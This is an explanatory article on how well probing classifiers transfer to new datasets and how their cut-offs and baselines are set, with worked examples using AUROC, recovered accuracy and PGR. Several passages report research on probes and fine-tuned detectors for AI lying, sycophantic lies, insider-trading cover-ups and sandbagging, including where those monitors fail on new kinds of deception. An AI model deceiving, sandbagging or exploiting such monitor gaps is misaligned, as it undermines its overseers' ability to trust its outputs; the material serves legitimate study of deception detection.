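# Measuring how well probing classifiers generalise to new data, and setting their thresholds

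## What is a probe, and what does it mean for one to generalise?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and predicts some property of what the network is processing. Researchers have trained probes to predict whether a statement is true, whether a model's answer to a medical question is correct, and whether a chatbot is lying to its user. Training the probe does not change the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the technique under that name and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers the paper studied, a probe near the input misclassified 94% of images and a probe near the output misclassified 31%. The later layers cannot have added information about the picture, so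 they must have put the existing information into a form that a simple classifier could use better.

A probe generalises to the extent that it still works on data unlike its training data. Measuring this requires several choices, and this section defines the terms needed to describe them.

### From activations to a verdict

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Anyone who builds a probe therefore has to choose a layer and a token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses the last token of each statement, because in models of this kind an activation can depend only on the text up to that token, so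 only the last token's activation can reflect the whole statement.

A linear probe is a list of weights, w, of the same length as the activation, a. Its score is the dot product w·a, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For example, with three numbers instead of 4,096, an activation of (2, −1, 0.5) and weights of (1, 0.5, −1.2) give a score of 2 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. Someone must then choose a cut-off to turn the score into a verdict. A score of 0.9 means "true" if the cut-off is 0, but "false" if it is 1.

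Two common ways to find w are difference-in-means and logistic regression. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. Logistic regression adjusts w until 1/(1 + e^(−w·a)) is as close as possible to 1 on the true statements and 0 on the false ones. Researchers often read that quantity as a probability, and a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found in *The Geometry of Truth* that the two methods generalise about equally well on larger models, but that logistic regression did better on the smallest model they tried.

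### Ten statements, scored

Suppose a probe for truth gives ten statements the following scores. The numbers are made up.

| Statement | Actually | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | 2.1 |
| Lima is in Peru | true | 1.6 |
| Nairobi is in Kenya | true | 0.9 |
| Toronto is in the United States | false | 0.7 |
| Osaka is in Japan | true | 0.4 |
| Vienna is in Germany | false | −0.2 |
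| Porto Alegre is in Brazil | true | −0.3 |
| Casablanca is in Egypt | false | −0.8 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | false | −1.1 |
| Lagos is in Norway | false | −1.9 |

Here the positives are the true statements and the negatives are the false ones. (For a lie detector, the positives would be the lies, because those are what the probe should flag.) At a cut-off of 0, the probe flags five statements as true. Four of these are among the five positives, so the true-positive rate (TPR) is 4/5, or 0.8. The other, the Toronto statement, is one of the five negatives, so the false-positive rate (FPR) is 1/5, or 0.2. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The probe correctly flags four positives and leaves four negatives unflagged, so its accuracy is 8 out of 10.

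All three figures belong to that one cut-off. Here is what happens when it moves, and what happens to accuracy if only one statement in ten is true while the TPR and FPR stay the same:

| Cut-off | TPR | FPR | Accuracy, half true | Accuracy, one in ten true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

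Three of the cut-offs give the same accuracy on the balanced set, but their errors differ. One raises no false alarms but misses two in five positives, while another catches every positive but wrongly flags two in five negatives. The last column is calculated as p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR), where p is the share of positives. The probe is the same in the last two columns, yet its accuracy at the strictest cut-off rises from 0.70 on the balanced set to 0.94 on the unbalanced one. Calling every statement false would score 0.90 on the unbalanced set without using any activations.

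So an accuracy figure means little without the cut-off and the class balance, and the cut-off can differ even within one table. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), for example, uses a fixed cut-off of 0.5 on the probability scale for its probes, but uses whichever cut-off maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate for the rival methods. If anything, this favours the rivals, which still did much worse than the probes on most of the benchmarks.

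AUROC does not require a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half. In the example there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a true and a false statement. Paris, Lima and Nairobi each score higher than all five false statements, which accounts for 15 pairs. Osaka scores higher than every false statement except Toronto, which adds four, and Porto Alegre scores higher than all but Toronto and Vienna, which adds three. The true statement therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.88. The name, "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", comes from an equivalent method, which plots TPR against FPR as the cut-off moves from high to low and measures the area under the curve.

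AUROC does not depend on class balance either. If each false statement appears nine times, only one statement in ten is true, and the probe ranks 198 of 225 pairs correctly, which is 0.88 again. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Values near 0 do occur, and they mean that the probe separates true statements from false ones but ranks them in reverse.

There is also a formula for AUROC when the scores within each class follow a bell curve. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use the textbook result AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the distance between the average positive and average negative scores, measured in within-class standard deviations. One standard deviation of separation gives an AUROC of 0.76, and two give 0.92. Adding the same amount to every score leaves s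 unchanged, which is why a probe can keep its AUROC on new data while its old cut-off stops working.

A probe in use needs a cut-off, so many studies report a second figure beside AUROC. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests probes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations, reports the TPR at an FPR of 1%. This is the share of real cases the probe catches when the cut-off is set so that it wrongly flags one in a hundred negatives. The paper leaves the entry blank for any dataset with fewer than 100 negatives, because the smallest FPR above zero is then more than 1%. In the ten statements above, which include five negatives, it is 20%.

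### Training, validation and test data

Scores on the training data are almost useless for judging a probe. A linear classifier with more weights than training examples can usually fit any assignment of labels, even a random one. Poulis and colleagues, for example, train a probe with 4,096 weights on 1,116 statements about cities. Researchers therefore split a dataset, fit the weights on the training part, and report results on a test part not used for fitting. Poulis and colleagues test on another 478 statements.

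The data often includes a third part, the validation data, which is used for choices other than fitting the weights. In mishajw (2024), *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a LessWrong post that later work on transfer can be compared with, each probe is defined by a training dataset, an algorithm and a layer. With eight algorithms and ten layers, each dataset yields 80 candidate probes. Whichever candidate scores highest does so partly by luck. Choosing the probe on the validation data and reporting its score on the test data keeps that luck out of the reported score, at least as long as both sets come from the same distribution as the data the probe will later be used on.

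### Source and target

To test whether a probe generalises, one trains it on a source dataset and tests it on a different target dataset. Marks and Tegmark built a set of such datasets from simple templates. In one, every statement places a city in a country ("The city of Baghdad is in China"). In another, every statement compares two numbers written as words ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). If a probe is trained on the city statements, testing it on held-out city statements is an in-distribution test. Testing it on the number comparisons is an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, because the topic and wording change and only the property that the labels record, truth, stays the same.

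A probe can fail this test because training on the source data may not separate truth from other properties that correlate with it. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, truth correlates at 0.85 with how probable the model finds the text. On the negated versions ("The city of Paris is not in France"), the correlation is −0.63. A probe that had learned probability would do well on the plain statements but get many of the negated ones backwards. Poulis and colleagues found this kind of reversal in their city probes from layers 4 to 10, which ranked plain statements almost perfectly but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both. Poulis and colleagues attribute the early-layer failure to a direction that tracks truth together with whether a sentence is affirmative or negative.

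Results for many sources and targets go into a grid. Here is a small one, again with invented AUROC values:

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on number comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Number comparisons | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The diagonal cells (0.99 and 0.98) are in-distribution scores, measured on held-out statements from the same dataset, and the off-diagonal cells are transfer scores. The grid need not be symmetric. Here the number probe does better on cities than the city probe does on numbers. Some sources make better training data than others. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that probes trained on word definitions transferred better than probes trained on city locations, which they attribute to the wider range of topics among the definitions. Poulis and colleagues put the training data in the rows,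 as above, while Marks and Tegmark put them in the columns, so it helps to check the axes before reading a published grid.

A transfer score needs a baseline, and the grid offers two. The first, in the same row, is the same probe's score on the kind of data it was trained on. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses this baseline for probes that judge answers to medical questions. It defines the transfer gap as the AUROC on textbook-style wording minus the AUROC on the same kind of facts in another style. The second baseline, in the same column, is the score of a probe trained on the target data.

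The two comparisons can give quite different results. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements that count cities in a list of two ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille"). It scored about 1.0 on its own test set and 0.57 on lists of five cities, a loss of about 0.43 along the row. But a probe trained on the five-city lists reached only 0.82 on them, so some of the loss comes from the target being hard for any linear probe at that layer. The gap down the column, 0.25, is the part related to transfer, though I would not call it a pure measure of transfer, since it also depends on how good the probe trained on the target is.

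Published results on how well probes transfer between datasets are mixed. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons in both directions ("larger" and "smaller") and got more than 95% accuracy on Spanish-to-English translations with the two larger models they tested. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B had AUROCs above 0.95 when tested on the same kind of data they were trained on. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds, also transferred well to the other four. But the same probes scored about 0.55, barely above chance, on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer for the one the user prefers. Training on all the datasets together brought performance back up on all of them, but this requires labelled sycophantic lies.

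Such labels are often missing. Labelled statements about cities are easy to collect, but it is much harder to collect labelled examples of a deception that no model has yet attempted or that nobody has yet caught. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even a detector trained on broad data. A transfer experiment uses a target with known labels as a stand-in for an unlabelled one.

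### Two meanings of "threshold"

The word "threshold" has two unrelated meanings in the literature, and both appear in mishajw's post. In the main text, a threshold is the accuracy to match, which is the test accuracy of the best probe trained on the target dataset. Dividing a transferred probe's accuracy by this threshold gives what mishajw calls recovered accuracy. In the appendix section "Thresholding", a threshold is a score that separates truths from lies. For most of the datasets, mishajw doesn't need one and instead checks whether the correct answer to a question scores higher than an incorrect answer to the same question. Two datasets consist of standalone statements that can't be paired this way, so for those mishajw picks the best-performing score from the ROC curve.

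From here on, *reference score* means the performance against which we judge transfer, and *cut-off* means the score above which a probe gives a positive verdict. Both could be 0.82, but only the reference score measures how well some probe did on a dataset; the cut-off is just a point on a probe's own scale.

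## How is transfer compared with a probe trained on the new data?

Researchers can use a results grid to compare a transferred probe's score with the same probe's in-distribution score, which shows how much performance it lost on the new data. They can also compare it with the score of a probe trained on the target dataset, to see how much of the readable information there the transferred probe found. Recovered accuracy expresses this second comparison as a percentage. To judge whether the probe is worth having, researchers need a third baseline that is not in the grid, the score of a method that needs no probe training, such as prompting a language model to judge the statement.

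### The probe's own score or a target-trained probe's score

The first two comparisons can disagree even about whether a probe got better or worse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether the intermediate answers in a model's reasoning are correct. Three of their datasets contain mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and the harder AIME) and one contains logic puzzles (KnowLogic). Here are some of their AUROC values for the reasoning model R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the two differences beside them:

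| Trained on | Tested on | Transfer score | Difference from own in-distribution score | Difference from target-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | GSM8K | 0.83 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| GSM8K | KnowLogic | 0.56 | −0.26 | −0.11 |
| KnowLogic | GSM8K | 0.77 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| KnowLogic | AIME | 0.81 | +0.14 | +0.01 |

The logic probe has an AUROC of only 0.67 on logic puzzles and scores 0.14 higher on AIME. A probe trained on AIME gets 0.80 there, so correctness in this model is apparently easier to read on mathematics problems than on logic puzzles. This difference also makes the GSM8K probe seem to transfer worse than it does. Its AUROC is 0.26 lower on the puzzles than on GSM8K, but even a probe trained on the puzzles scores 0.15 lower there than the GSM8K probe does on GSM8K.

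*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts in machine learning, gives the general argument for comparing a transferred model with one trained on the new data, using the same test examples for both. Suppose a model learns to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields and then does worse on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in North American fields, the task is harder for every model, including one trained on North American photographs. Testing both models on the same North American photographs removes this difference in difficulty.

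For a fair comparison, the reference model needs about as much labelled target data as the transferred model had from the source. None of the ten WILDS datasets had enough. For the wheat photographs, the benchmark's creators trained the reference model on a mixture of images from the two regions. It scored 63.3% on the North American test images, against 49.6% for the model trained without any North American images. They note that this reference model may score lower than one trained only on target data, because it has to fit both regions at once.

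Probes need much less data than image models, so the second comparison is practical for them. It is still mainly a research tool, because anyone with enough labelled target data to train a good reference probe could use that probe instead.

### How recovered accuracy works

*How well do truth probes generalise?* expresses the second comparison as a percentage. mishajw ran the study in 2024 on Llama-2-13b-chat, which Meta released in 2023, to find out whether the model has one general notion of truth. If it does, a probe trained on true and false statements about one subject should also work on other subjects.

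The procedure for a given target dataset is:

1. Train a suite of probes on the target's training data, one for every combination of algorithm and layer.
2. Pick the probe with the highest accuracy on the target's validation data.
3. Measure that probe's accuracy on the target's test data. This is the reference score.
4. Measure the transferred probe's accuracy on the same test data and divide it by the reference score.
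5. If the result is above 100%, count it as 100%.

For example, if the reference score is 90% and the transferred probe is right 72% of the time, it recovers 72/90, or 80%, of the reference score. If it is right 93% of the time, the ratio is 103%, but the cap reduces this to 100% and hides the fact that the transferred probe did better than the reference. The reference probe has an advantage over an ordinary probe trained on the target data because it is the best of 80 candidates.

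The 18 datasets came from three earlier papers. Eight contain questions about a passage with two possible answers, such as whether a review is positive. Five contain general knowledge, science and reading questions with up to five possible answers. Their prompts end by mentioning the probability that a given answer is plausible. The other five are based on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements about cities, translations and numbers.

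Four of the eight algorithms, including difference-in-means and logistic regression, learn from the true and false labels. The other four look for structure in the activations without labels, such as the direction along which the activations vary most, but still need labels to decide which end of the direction means "true". Training each algorithm on each of the 18 datasets at ten of the model's 40 layers gives 8 × 18 × 10 = 1,440 probes, and testing each probe on all 18 datasets takes 25,920 evaluations. mishajw trained each probe on 400 questions and tested it on 2,000 others, or fewer where the dataset was small.

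On the 16 datasets with paired answers, where accuracy doesn't involve a cut-off, the probe only has to score the correct answer above the incorrect one. This is a more lenient test than judging each answer by itself. Suppose that the answers to two questions get these scores:

| Question | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Second | −0.5 | −1.2 |

The probe ranks both pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. But no cut-off classifies all four answers correctly, because the incorrect answer to the first question scores higher than the correct answer to the second. The best cut-off gets three of the four right. A probe with high recovered accuracy on paired questions could therefore do noticeably worse as a detector, which must usually classify one statement at a time.

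The two datasets without pairs contain statements that join two claims about cities with "and" or "or". For these, mishajw took a cut-off from the ROC curve, apparently using the test data's labels to choose it (an oracle cut-off).

### What the study found

Probes from layer 9 and earlier did poorly. From layer 13 on, 36% of probes recovered more than 80% of the reference accuracy. The best probe recovered 92.8% on average. It used difference-in-means at layer 21 and was trained on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries to classify by topic. mishajw picked it by counting pairwise wins against other probes on the validation data. Changing its algorithm, layer or training dataset usually made little difference.

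Linear discriminant analysis starts from the difference in means and adjusts the direction to allow for how other features of the activations vary together. It improved accuracy in distribution but generalised much worse than the other algorithms. Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, commented that they had found the same thing. Someone choosing an algorithm by its in-distribution accuracy might well have picked the worst one for transfer.

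mishajw took the 36% as evidence for a single notion of truth in the model. The fact that recovery was incomplete suggested two possible complications: other features might interfere with the truth direction differently in each dataset, or the model might represent truth in several ways that are closely correlated. The figures can't separate these explanations. They also leave out most of the probes, since 64% of those from the middle and later layers didn't reach 80%.

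How impressive 80% is depends on the reference scores.

### Could a random probe score 100%?

A reader of the post objected that a random probe would get 100% recovered accuracy. This would be true if each probe's accuracy were divided by that of the same kind of probe trained on the target data. A probe that guesses at random is right half the time whatever its training data, so its recovered accuracy would be 50% divided by 50%, or 100%.

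mishajw replied that each dataset has a single reference score, taken from the best probe across all the algorithms. A random probe therefore has to compete with the best real one, and would probably do badly.

The reply deals with the objection as the reader put it. But it works much better for some datasets than for others, as these calculations show:

| Reference score | What a coin-flip probe recovers | Accuracy needed to recover 80% |
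|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 50% | 79% |
| 80% | 63% | 64% |
| 62.5% | 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 83% | 48% |

A coin flip recovers only about half the accuracy of a nearly perfect reference probe, but it recovers 83% of the accuracy of one that is right only 60% of the time, which passes the 80% mark. Nearly every probe therefore appears to generalise to a dataset on which no probe works well.

The post gives only one actual reference score, 99.3%, for the dataset of city claims joined by "and". That dataset did so well in the transfer results that mishajw suspected its reference was too low. mishajw wrote that the other reference scores "seemed sensible" and might go into the appendix, but they aren't there. mishajw's code repository for the study, *Representation Engineering*, has scripts to rerun the analysis but doesn't list the scores either.

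By a rough estimate, the 36% probably doesn't include many probes that were no better than chance. As checks on the code, mishajw expected probes to reach about 100% on the five datasets of simple statements and 80% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. If they did, and the other 12 reference scores were all as low as 60%, a coin-flip probe would recover 73% on average, which is still below 80%. However, that leaves only seven percentage points between a useless probe and one that appears good, and readers can't tell how accurate the estimate is without the reference scores.

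### When the reference score is too high

A low reference score makes the transferred probe look better than it is. A high one can also mislead, because a probe trained on the target dataset may learn a pattern that holds only in that dataset, and the transferred probe then compares poorly because it hasn't learned that pattern.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran into this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, a few months before mishajw's post, with a measure of the same form. They studied reward models, which judge which of two responses better follows an instruction. Their measure, elicitation, is S/T, where S is a model's accuracy on the target after training on the source, and T is its accuracy on the target after training on the target. For example, a version of LLaMA-30B trained on Python problems was right 84% of the time on questions about US history, which gave an elicitation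 of 87%.

Clymer and colleagues interpret T as the share of examples the model is capable of getting right, and S/T as the share of those it does get right. This only works if every correct answer reflects the model's capability, which isn't true of lucky guesses.

They found that training on the target can make T too high in two ways. First, the model can learn new facts or skills from the target data, so T no longer measures what it was capable of beforehand. To limit this, they trained on at most 650 target examples. Second, the target data can contain cues that give the answer away. In their sycophancy datasets, which test whether a model prefers responses that flatter the user's opinions, the correct answers correlated perfectly with particular prompts, so a model trained on these datasets could score well just by recognising the prompts.

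To fix this, they built a second dataset, the "target reference", with the giveaway prompts removed, and measured T on that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model trained on the original data gets 99%, and one trained and tested on the cleaned data gets 80%. If the transferred model gets 72%, it recovers 73% of the first reference score but 90% of the second. The second figure is a better measure of transfer, because the transferred model had no chance to learn the cue.

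The remedy can be used only if someone has noticed the cue, and Clymer and colleagues used the target itself as the reference for most of their datasets. It also means that S comes from the original test data and T from the cleaned data, so one set may be harder than the other for reasons unrelated to transfer, as in the wheat example. That problem seems worth accepting when the cue is as strong as the one in the sycophancy data, but less clearly so when the cue is weak.

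### When the reference score is too low

A target-trained probe can also be a poor probe. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained probes on seven benchmarks of short questions to predict whether a model's answers are correct. They then applied these probes to single factual claims that the same model had made in longer texts, such as biographies. With the model Qwen-3-8B, averaging the outputs of three such probes gave an AUROC of 0.738 on claims from biographies. They also trained probes on biography claims directly, using different numbers of labels:

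| Labels for the reference probe | Reference AUROC | Transfer score as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.648 | 114% |
| 128 | 0.724 | 102% |
| 256 | 0.782 | 94% |

The transferred probes are the same in every row, and whether they beat the reference probe depends on how many labelled examples it was trained on. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of probe use different features of the model, but a reference score clearly needs to be reported with its sample size.

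The reference probe sometimes fails in a more basic way. Some of the features that Srey and colleagues tested reduce all of a model's activations to one number, so a linear probe learns little more than whether high values mean "correct" or "incorrect". Probes trained on the target data sometimes learned this the wrong way round, while probes trained on another dataset happened to get it right. Srey and colleagues warn against treating the resulting improvement as a benefit of the shift, because it is a sign that the feature is unstable.

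### Using the reference to find out why transfer fails

The score of a probe trained on the target data can help explain a transfer failure as well as measure it. If that probe also does badly, the information may not be linearly decodable. If it does well, the information is linearly decodable and the transferred probe is using the wrong direction.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) made this comparison in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with examples of the model lying in simple role-play scenarios. One target dataset contains reports by a model acting as a trader that has used inside information. In another, the trader has already hidden the insider trading and is asked to confirm that it did nothing wrong. The third covers sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a task.

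Yoo and Skapars first found the 100 directions (principal components) along which the role-play activations vary most. They then trained reference probes on each target using only these directions. The table also includes a third kind of probe, which is explained below the table.

| Target | Trained on role-play | Role-play probe on components chosen with target labels | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
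| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

(On the remaining target, the confirmation, the role-play probe already had an AUROC of 0.874, against 0.950 for the reference, which left little to explain.)

The reference probes show that the 100 components contain enough information to detect sandbagging fairly well, but the role-play probe doesn't use it. Yoo and Skapars therefore searched for a better subset of components. Their search starts with none and repeatedly adds the component that most improves the AUROC on the target, stopping when no addition improves it by more than 0.001. It selected 8 to 15 components, depending on the target. With these components, the probe nearly matches one trained on the target, although its weights still come from role-play data.

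The probe reached that near match with help from labelled target examples, which the search used to choose the components. Yoo and Skapars tested the result on other examples from the same dataset, but they still call it an upper bound. It shows that role-play data can produce a good sandbagging probe if someone already knows which components to use.

To find the components without target labels, they gave a language model the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component. The model described how the two sets differed and rated how likely that difference was to help detect deception elsewhere. Two separate runs gave the top rating to the same 19 components. A probe on these 19 reached 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, closing 78% of the gap between the ordinary role-play probe and the one that used target labels. On sandbagging it reached only 0.662, closing 25%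 of the gap. These are the relevant results for a user without target labels, but they come from one model and one source dataset.

### Is the probe worth having?

A transferred probe can recover most of the reference accuracy and still be pointless if a simpler method does just as well. In *How well do truth probes generalise?*, mishajw tested probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with plausible but false answers, to see whether they detected anything beyond how likely a statement sounds. Of the probes that recovered more than 80% of the reference accuracy, 94.6% did. But mishajw adds that many of the probes did worse than prompting the model for a calibrated judgement.

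The comparison changes the conclusion more in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), which tests probes for errors in a model's answers across ten datasets. In distribution, the probes did much better than a simple baseline that uses the model's confidence in the tokens of its answer. On trivia questions, for example, Mistral-7b-Instruct's probe had an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.75 for the baseline. The transferred probes also mostly scored above 0.5, which looked like evidence of a general truth signal. But when the researchers subtracted the baseline's scores, little of the advantage was left, except between tasks that need similar skills.

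The scores above 0.5 are also less impressive than they look, because the study counts an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 to allow for probes that learned the right direction with the wrong sign. No probe can score below 0.5 under this rule, so even random probes will usually score a little above it.

Srey and colleagues found a similar tie with newer models. On eight kinds of long text, their best transferred probe for Qwen-3-8B averaged 0.687, while a simple calculation from the model's output scores, which needs no training, averaged 0.684. On the other two models they tested, methods without training were often as good as or better than the probes.

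Clymer and colleagues include this third comparison in their measure. Their baseline picks the response to which the untrained model assigns the higher probability. Its accuracy is Z, and they measure what training on the source adds as (S − Z)/T, which they call differential elicitation. On their 15 hardest shifts, the best method they tried averaged 12% and ordinary fine-tuning averaged 4%. A method that matched T on every shift would have averaged 48%.

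Some results are more encouraging. The probe in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) predicts whether a model will eventually solve a mathematics problem, so that the model can stop early on problems it would get wrong. After training on GSM8K, the probe did almost as well on OlympiadBench, which has harder problems, as a probe trained on that dataset. The gap was slightly larger when the probe was trained on OlympiadBench and tested on GSM8K. In both directions, the transferred probe beat every rival method, even when compared with whichever rival did best at each rate of stopping early. Both datasets contain mathematics problems, so this is a smaller shift than many of the others.

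The right baseline depends on what the probe might be exploiting. A probe for harmful requests might only be detecting alarming words, and comparing it with a classifier that sees the text but not the activations can test for that. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) recommends including such a classifier beside every probe, on at least one dataset that the probe was not trained on. Its probes had a clear advantage over the text classifier on XSTest, the source of their training data, but a much weaker one on OR-Bench, an independent dataset.

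In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to answer whether they had lied, rather than training probes. They trained the models on half of the lie types and tested them on the other half. Prompting was the strongest alternative to these detectors.

Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types included in training. On the held-out types, the AUROC was only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same models without fine-tuning. Combining more kinds of training data didn't help. Detectors trained on other lies again did especially badly on sandbagging, although a detector trained on one kind of feigned inability did transfer to another. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface features of each setting.

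Larger models often did better with a prompt alone. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 at recognising its own lies, but this isn't directly comparable with the Gemma detectors' results, which came from different transcripts. The labels may also favour prompting, because GPT-5, another prompted model, made the final decision about which responses counted as lies and changed about a quarter of the original labels. Even so, if a detector hardly improves on prompting its own base model, it isn't worth collecting data to train it, however well it does in distribution.

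## What should count as 0% and 100%, and should the result be clipped?

A transferred probe that recovers 100% of its reference score does exactly as well as the reference. If the percentage is simply the probe's score divided by the reference score, even a coin flip recovers at least half of any reference accuracy, as the previous section showed. To make 0% mean "useless", one has to subtract a baseline from both scores before dividing, and studies differ in which baseline they subtract.

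### One formula, three floors

Let s be the transferred probe's score, c the ceiling (the score that counts as 100%) and f the floor (the score that counts as 0%). The percentage is then (s − f)/(c − f). The three common measures are all versions of this formula with different floors:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning of 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ratio | s/c | everything wrong |
| Chance-corrected ratio | (s − 0.5)/(c − 0.5) | no better than guessing |
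| Performance gap recovered (PGR) | (s − floor)/(ceiling − floor) | no better than some chosen weak method |

Setting 0% at chance level rather than at an AUROC of 0 can change the impression a result gives. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained probes to detect several types of lie. With the most training data and full access to the model, their AUROC averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. The plain ratio of the two is 68%, which suggests that about two thirds of the performance survived, while the chance-corrected ratio is 35%. Given 100 pairs of a lie and an honest reply, guessing would rank 50 correctly on average. The probes would rank 67 correctly on new types of lie, 17 more than guessing, and 99 on the familiar type, 49 more than guessing. The chance-corrected ratio is 17/49, or 35%.

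The 0.5 in the chance-corrected formula is always right for AUROC, but it is right for accuracy only when the classes are balanced. On the unbalanced set in the first section, it would be 0.9, the accuracy from calling every statement false.

The general formula can also be written as 1 − (c − s)/(c − f). Raising the floor, f, shrinks the denominator but leaves the shortfall, c − s, unchanged, so it lowers the percentage of any probe that scores below the ceiling. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if their floors are defined the same way.

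A percentage can also fall because the ceiling has risen. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, as the training set grew to about 560 examples, probes on the model's hidden activations kept about the same AUROC on new types of lie, while their in-distribution AUROC kept rising. With the in-distribution score as the ceiling, any of the three percentages would fall as the training set grew, even though the probes had become no worse at detecting new types of lie.

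### Where PGR comes from

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced PGR for a problem that had nothing to do with probes. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they had a small model supervise a large one:

1. Fine-tune the small model on correct labels. Its test performance is the floor.
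2. Have the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tune the large model on those labels. Its test performance is s.
3. Fine-tune the large model on correct labels. Its test performance is the ceiling.

If the three accuracies are 60%, 70% and 80%, the large model has recovered half of the gap, so PGR is 50%. The floor has a clear meaning here, because a large model that copied its supervisor exactly, including its errors, would get a PGR of 0%.

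The median PGR over 22 language datasets was about 25% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a training term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers. On the human preference data used to train ChatGPT, PGR was usually only about 10%. Later studies of weak-to-strong training, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), used the same formula.

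### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) adapted PGR to probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They wanted to find out whether a probe can read the correct answer from a model's activations while the model itself gives a wrong one. To get models that err in a known way, they fine-tuned eight open language models on 12 datasets of yes-or-no questions, with a separate copy for each combination of model and dataset. Each copy learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, the Bob answers treat a sum as correct when its first digit is one too high, so "23 + 45 = 78" counts as true and "23 + 45 = 68" as false.

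In their hardest transfer test, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, in Alice prompts, and tested it on the hardest quarter, in Bob prompts. (For addition, difficulty is the size of the smaller number.) The correct answer and the model's answer are nearly always the same on the training data, so the probe could learn to detect either, but the two answers diverge on the test data.

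The floor and the ceiling are also AUROC values of probes, both trained on the model's final layer:

- The floor comes from a probe trained on the Bob labels in Bob prompts. It shows how well one could do by reading off the model's misleading answer.
- The ceiling comes from a probe trained on the correct labels in Alice prompts, where the model is trying to be right.

Mallen and colleagues used probes for this instead of the models' own answers because some models had not fully learned to tell the two names apart, though they report similar results either way. The ceiling in the results table comes from hard Alice questions, so s and c come from different prompts. This makes little difference on average, because a probe trained on correct labels in Bob prompts reached 0.862, compared with 0.867 for the ceiling.

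The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which reads the activations for each question twice, once with each answer added to the end. Its average AUROC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The three measures give:

- plain ratio: 0.79/0.87 = 91%
- chance-corrected ratio: 0.29/0.37 = 78%
- PGR: 0.26/0.34 = 76% (the paper reports 75%, from unrounded values)

The last two are close only because the average floor happens to be near 0.5. On individual datasets it often isn't, and then a probe that knows nothing can get almost any PGR:

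| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | PGR of a probe with an AUROC of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.26 | 0.82 | 43% |
| Subtraction | 0.37 | 0.90 | 25% |
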